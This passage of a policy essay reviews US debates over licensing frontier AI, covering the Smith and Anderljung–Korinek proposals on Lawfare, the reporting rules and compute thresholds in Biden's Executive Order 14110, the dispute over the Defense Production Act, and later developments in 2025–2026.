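In June, Baker and Mark MacCarthy argued on Lawfare's *Cyberlaw Podcast* over whether AI needed new laws. MacCarthy dismissed talk of human extinction as a science-fiction distraction from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. Baker replied that lawsuits and existing agencies were already dealing with many of those issues. When the framework came out in September, Jim Dempsey called it an "odd-couple" proposal on the same podcast. He saw some room for agreement in Congress but was not optimistic that anything would pass.

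### The OpenAI board crisis

In the meantime, the White House relied on voluntary safety commitments that seven leading AI companies made in July 2023. Baker called some of the commitments empty. After events at OpenAI in November, Lawfare's writers could argue that voluntary commitments were not enough.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, which had a legal duty to build AGI that benefits everyone, and investors' returns were capped. On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed around $13 billion to OpenAI, quickly offered him a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. The board rehired him within days, and two of the members who had voted to fire him resigned.

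Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that the crisis at OpenAI tested self-regulation under favourable conditions. The board had the legal power to put caution ahead of profit, and some of its members wanted to. When they used that power, the staff and the main investor undid the decision. They concluded that a company cannot credibly commit to moving slowly, because the commercial and scientific pressures are too strong. They compared AI to cybersecurity, where the government had spent years promoting voluntary frameworks while companies kept shipping insecure software.

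The essay is persuasive about the weakness of boards, but it relies on one company and an early account of events. Lostri and her co-authors admitted that the details were sketchy. The board's public complaint was about Altman's candour, and the safety motive was partly an inference. The failure of a board also does not prove that a regulator would do better. The essay expressly leaves open what government rules should look like and whether regulation was the right strategy on balance.

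### Licences for the data centre, the training and the release

On 3 January 2024, Lawfare published *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), by Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Smith began with the OpenAI crisis and cited the Blumenthal–Hawley framework as one proposal for licensing. He divided the development of a frontier model into three stages, each of which a government could license. A developer first gathers thousands of specialised chips in a computing cluster, then trains the model on them, and finally deploys it, either through a website or by releasing it for anyone to download.

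Smith used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how this could work. Microsoft, which supplies the hardware that trains ChatGPT, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a frontier model in one of the approved centres, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith was also open to a single licence for the whole process, or to making the licence to deploy depend on how safely the company had trained the model.

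The reason for starting so early is that a foreign government could steal a dangerous model from a poorly secured data centre before its developer applies to release it. Marcus's review before release would come too late to prevent that.

Smith proposed conditions on security, testing and monitoring. Developers would have to secure their models, including through background controls against insiders and hardware protection for the model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. They would also have to test their models at regular intervals during training, again before deployment and continually afterwards, partly through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. To get a licence to deploy a model, they would have to show that it behaved safely and fix any problems the tests had found. After release, they would monitor users' prompts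 and the model's answers, and report new dangers.

Smith thought no existing agency was a perfect fit. The Commerce Department was about to receive reports on advanced models under President Biden's executive order, and it had experience with export controls on chips. The Energy Department had national laboratories, large computers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith thought any regulator would need technical staff, money, computing power and, above all, speed.

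The day after Smith's essay, Lawfare published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), which supported licences for deployment and potentially for development. Anderljung and Korinek noted that, under existing law, it was unclear how the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, even if the Commerce Department learned of the release beforehand. For the riskiest systems, they suggested a "safety case", in which the company has to persuade the regulator that the risk is acceptable, rather than the regulator having to prove that the model is dangerous. They thought this was fair because companies know far more about their models than regulators do.

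### Entry barriers, immature tests and the drug comparison

Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said that American companies might fall behind China and that small firms might face burdens only a company like OpenAI could handle. Marcus added that a regulator captured by industry might only "keep out the little players".

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, developed this objection in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). His agency had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, licences enriched the companies that held them, and broadcasters gradually weakened the public duties attached. He also thought AI licences would be easy to avoid. The commission had to hunt for pirate radio stations, one of which was just a laptop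 and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and free downloadable models would make "pirate AI" even easier. Wheeler wanted a new agency and binding standards for everyone who offers AI, but no licensing requirement.

Smith acknowledged that excessive rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies", but his only answer was that policymakers should design the rules carefully. Anderljung and Korinek argued more fully that training a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so licences would affect only a few rich companies, and that governments could subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against the largest. This is a good reply as long as only frontier models need a licence. It is weaker for a newcomer trying to build one, who would have to pay legal costs on top of computing costs.

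Their essay also supports Wheeler's point about free models. A downloadable model roughly as capable as GPT-3 appeared about two years after the original. A licence could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability and allow time to prepare defences, but it could not prevent that spread permanently. An American licence also would not bind developers abroad, as Durbin noted at the hearing.

The weakness of AI testing is a more serious problem for Smith's proposal. He wrote that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy" and that developers still discovered new abilities after release. He therefore wanted to require more testing and fund research into better methods. But his deployment licence would require a company to show that its model is safe, and in early 2024 nobody had a reliable way to do that. A regulator would have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse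 nearly all of them. Anderljung and Korinek proposed putting the burden of proof on companies, which would let a regulator refuse a licence when the evidence is poor but wouldn't improve the evidence. Smith's security conditions are more workable, because an inspector can check how a company guards its model weights without understanding how the model works.

Blumenthal made a related point at the hearing, telling the witnesses that they would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked scientific expertise of its own.

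Other critics doubted the comparison with medicines. A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated purpose and what harm it does, but a general-purpose model has no defined list of uses. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* noted that the United States had never had a single regulator for software or computers, and asked what field of expertise an AI regulator would have. *AI Regulation*, an essay from Stanford, describes a wider danger of "regulatory mismatch", where a rule does not suit the harm it is meant to prevent.

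Smith's plan avoids part of this objection because its conditions run from the data centre to the monitoring of daily use, rather than relying on one examination before sale. Anderljung and Korinek preferred to compare AI with aviation, where the government approves the aircraft but also has rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers. When deciding on approval, a regulator must still judge a product that people will use in ways nobody has listed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, so that the law would not have to define dangerous models or uses.

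Neither Lawfare essay discussed the First Amendment at length, although Wittes and Rozenshtein had debated it on the same site. If courts treated a model's output as fully protected speech, they could see a rule requiring permission before release as a prior restraint, which American judges are especially reluctant to allow.

### After the framework

Congress did not pass a licensing law, and Altman stopped asking for one. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. In 2023 he had also mentioned the risk of falling behind China, but as one that a well-designed agency could avoid. The reversal lends some support to Baker's suspicion, though one would also expect it from an executive who had come to think the race was closer. Lawfare returned to Altman's sincerity in April 2026,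 when Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Lawfare Daily*, discussed a *New Yorker* article on whether he can be trusted, including how he presents OpenAI to regulators.

Hawley and Blumenthal went on to write narrower bills together. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, one of Smith's candidates, before deploying them. A developer that refused would face fines of at least a million dollars a day. The bill did not set a standard that models had to meet, so it partly avoided the problem of immature tests. In other bills that year, the senators took up the framework's sections on personal data and children.

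## What Biden's executive order required, and how Lawfare read it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. The order had no licensing scheme. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explained that a president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but can bind private companies only with a power that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

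Most of the order therefore told agencies to write guidance, carry out studies or hire staff. Biden relied on two existing statutes to get information from companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for securing defence supplies, to demand reports from AI developers. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as the basis for rules on the foreign customers of cloud companies.

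### The reports in section 4.2

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly applicable model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition also covers models that could easily be modified to do these things, and models whose developers have added safeguards.

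Companies had to report on three matters:

1. **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
2. **Model weights.** They had to state who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them.
3. **Red-teaming.** They had to hand over test results and describe what they had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

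The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model on it.

Unlike the licences Smith proposed, Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models and gave the department no power to stop a training run or a release.

The department also had to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities, keeping records of names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Blue and Shankar (2024), in *Cloud Wars*, called computing power an arbitrary indicator of malicious activity and noted that attackers had alternatives to the cloud. An attacker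 can also use a model that someone else has trained, in which case there is no training run to report.

### Which models were over the line

The order told the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters the reporting rules covered, and to update the definition regularly. In the meantime it set interim thresholds:

- For most models, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training, meaning individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.
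- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³ operations, a thousandth as much.
- For clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Morrison Foerster estimated that the cluster rule would apply to a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient, so they would take longer.

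A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as 6 × parameters × word-pieces of training text. For each word-piece, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion word-pieces, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. That is very close to the published figure of 3.14 × 10²³ and about 1/318 of the general threshold.

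Now take a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion word-pieces of training text:

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

This model is 10 per cent below the threshold, so its developer would not have to report it under the interim rule. With 17 trillion word-pieces, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the developer would have to report, though the extra text might make little difference to what the model can do.

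The White House meant the threshold to exclude current models but probably catch the next generation, according to an account of the official briefing that Morrison Foerster quoted. The firm expected some companies to build models just under the threshold, as Nvidia had designed chips just within American export limits.

The order also defined dual-use models by what they could do, while the interim thresholds measured only computing power. Morrison Foerster thought this was probably because any model over a threshold would automatically meet the definition. That is doubtful for biological models, since a model trained on DNA could exceed the threshold of 10²³ operations without being useful in a wide range of contexts.

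### Lawfare's coverage

Lawfare first covered the order in podcasts. In *chinatalk emergency pod ai executive order!*, an episode of *ChinaTalk* on Lawfare's site, Schneider and three think-tank analysts discussed what a developer would have to do to train GPT-5, and whether that was enough. On 2 November, Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues (2023) discussed on *Rational Security* whether the order was a responsible step or would put American AI in "a regulatory cage". Section 4.2 constrained developers only loosely, because it prohibited nothing. Its main burdens on them were paperwork and the disclosure of sensitive information to the government.

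A month later, *The Lawfare Podcast* covered the industry's view in an episode with Bill Wright, who handled government affairs for Elastic, a search company (Gluck, Wright and Patja, 2023). The topics included whether the order could help smaller companies keep up and whether companies could dictate how they complied. Few small companies could afford the 10²⁶ operations that triggered the reporting rules, so the rules hardly affected them. Large developers had some freedom until NIST issued its guidance, because they only had to report tests they had chosen to run.

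Lawfare published its fullest account of the order on 3 January 2024. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises all 13 sections and gives the deadlines for many of the tasks. It is a good guide to what each agency had to do, but it leaves out the 10²⁶ threshold, so readers could not tell from it which models the reporting rules covered.

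Much of the order had nothing to do with catastrophe. Extreme risks appear mainly in section 4. Besides the reporting rules, that section required the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The White House science office had to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research had to make sure that purchases came from suppliers who followed it. The order gave much less space to the danger of a model escaping human control. That danger appears in the definition of a dual-use model, and the interim list of red-team tests includes self-replication.

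Other sections dealt with more familiar problems. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers who use AI and guidance on paying workers monitored by AI. The attorney general had to report on AI in criminal justice, and other agencies had to address discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits. Under the privacy section, the White House budget office had to identify the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

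Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the order a triumph for "singularists", people who believe AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade. That description fits section 4.2 better than the rest of the order. Section 4.2 required developers to report on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. On labour and civil rights, the order relied mostly on guidance, studies and agencies' existing powers.

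### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The order did not specify which part of the Defense Production Act it was using. LawAI identified section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defence, and its last survey of AI was in 1994.

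Opposition grew as the first deadlines approached. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) described a campaign by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against this use of emergency powers. An opinion piece in The Hill argued that presidents had traditionally used the Act to prioritize government orders or finance production, but Biden was using it to regulate a new technology without consulting Congress. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House panel in March 2024 that the president had no authority to impose these duties on private companies. According to The Washington Times (2024), he also objected that the government would be monitoring an entire industry for risks unrelated to production.

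The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the Act. The Act's definition of "national defense" helps that argument because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order also described its purpose in terms of supply, as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

LawAI considered the critics' public arguments legally dubious, including the claim that the Act is about production, not restriction. Its own concern was that AI companies would have to report indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had called even the peacetime collection of industrial data an inappropriate intrusion. LawAI's objection seems to me stronger than the critics', though it is more about how far the power extends than whether the Act covers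 AI. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

The argument returned in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published on Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) explained that Biden had used the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use its much stronger power to make companies accept contracts. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI, but it did not make every demand lawful. Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, also noted that Republicans had called Biden's milder reporting rules "overreach".

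### What agencies did before the revocation

By 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department was requiring companies to submit reports, according to LawAI. The department announced this on social media and at first published no rules or details, so outsiders could not tell what companies were submitting. The White House announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline. An essay on Lawfare cited the White House announcement as evidence that the United States meant to lead on AI governance, and predicted that the order's requirements would almost certainly take effect before the European Union's AI Act.

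Work on the order continued through 2024. NIST published guidance on generative AI in July. On 9 September the Commerce Department proposed new technical thresholds for the reporting rules, as the law firm Covington & Burling noted. In October Biden signed the national security memorandum that the order had called for.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, cited by the legal database Counsel Stack. The Lawfare essay had been right about the order's speed, but Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so Trump could revoke it the same way. Trump's replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan, but it did not require developers to report on their models.

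### Computing power as a trigger for regulation

The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use after the order ended. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, noted that a US framework for controlling the spread of AI used the same figure, while the EU's AI Act used 10²⁵. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, warned that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

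By late 2026 there was evidence of the opposite problem. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan said only "most".

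Under Biden's interim threshold, then, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable. Raising the threshold to keep the number of models manageable would exempt even more of them, while lowering it enough to cover them would also cover many weaker models whose developers use computing power less efficiently. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish accepted that this might affect his company more than most. The trillion-parameter model in the example above would be at nine times that threshold. Altman told the senators in 2023 that such a threshold would need updating as methods improved, and that applies to 10²⁵ too.

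McCandlish wanted regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computing power went into them. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 moved in that direction by setting up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, judged this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. But the same section of Trump's order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, so officials gain no new power to hold back a model that crosses the benchmark's danger threshold.
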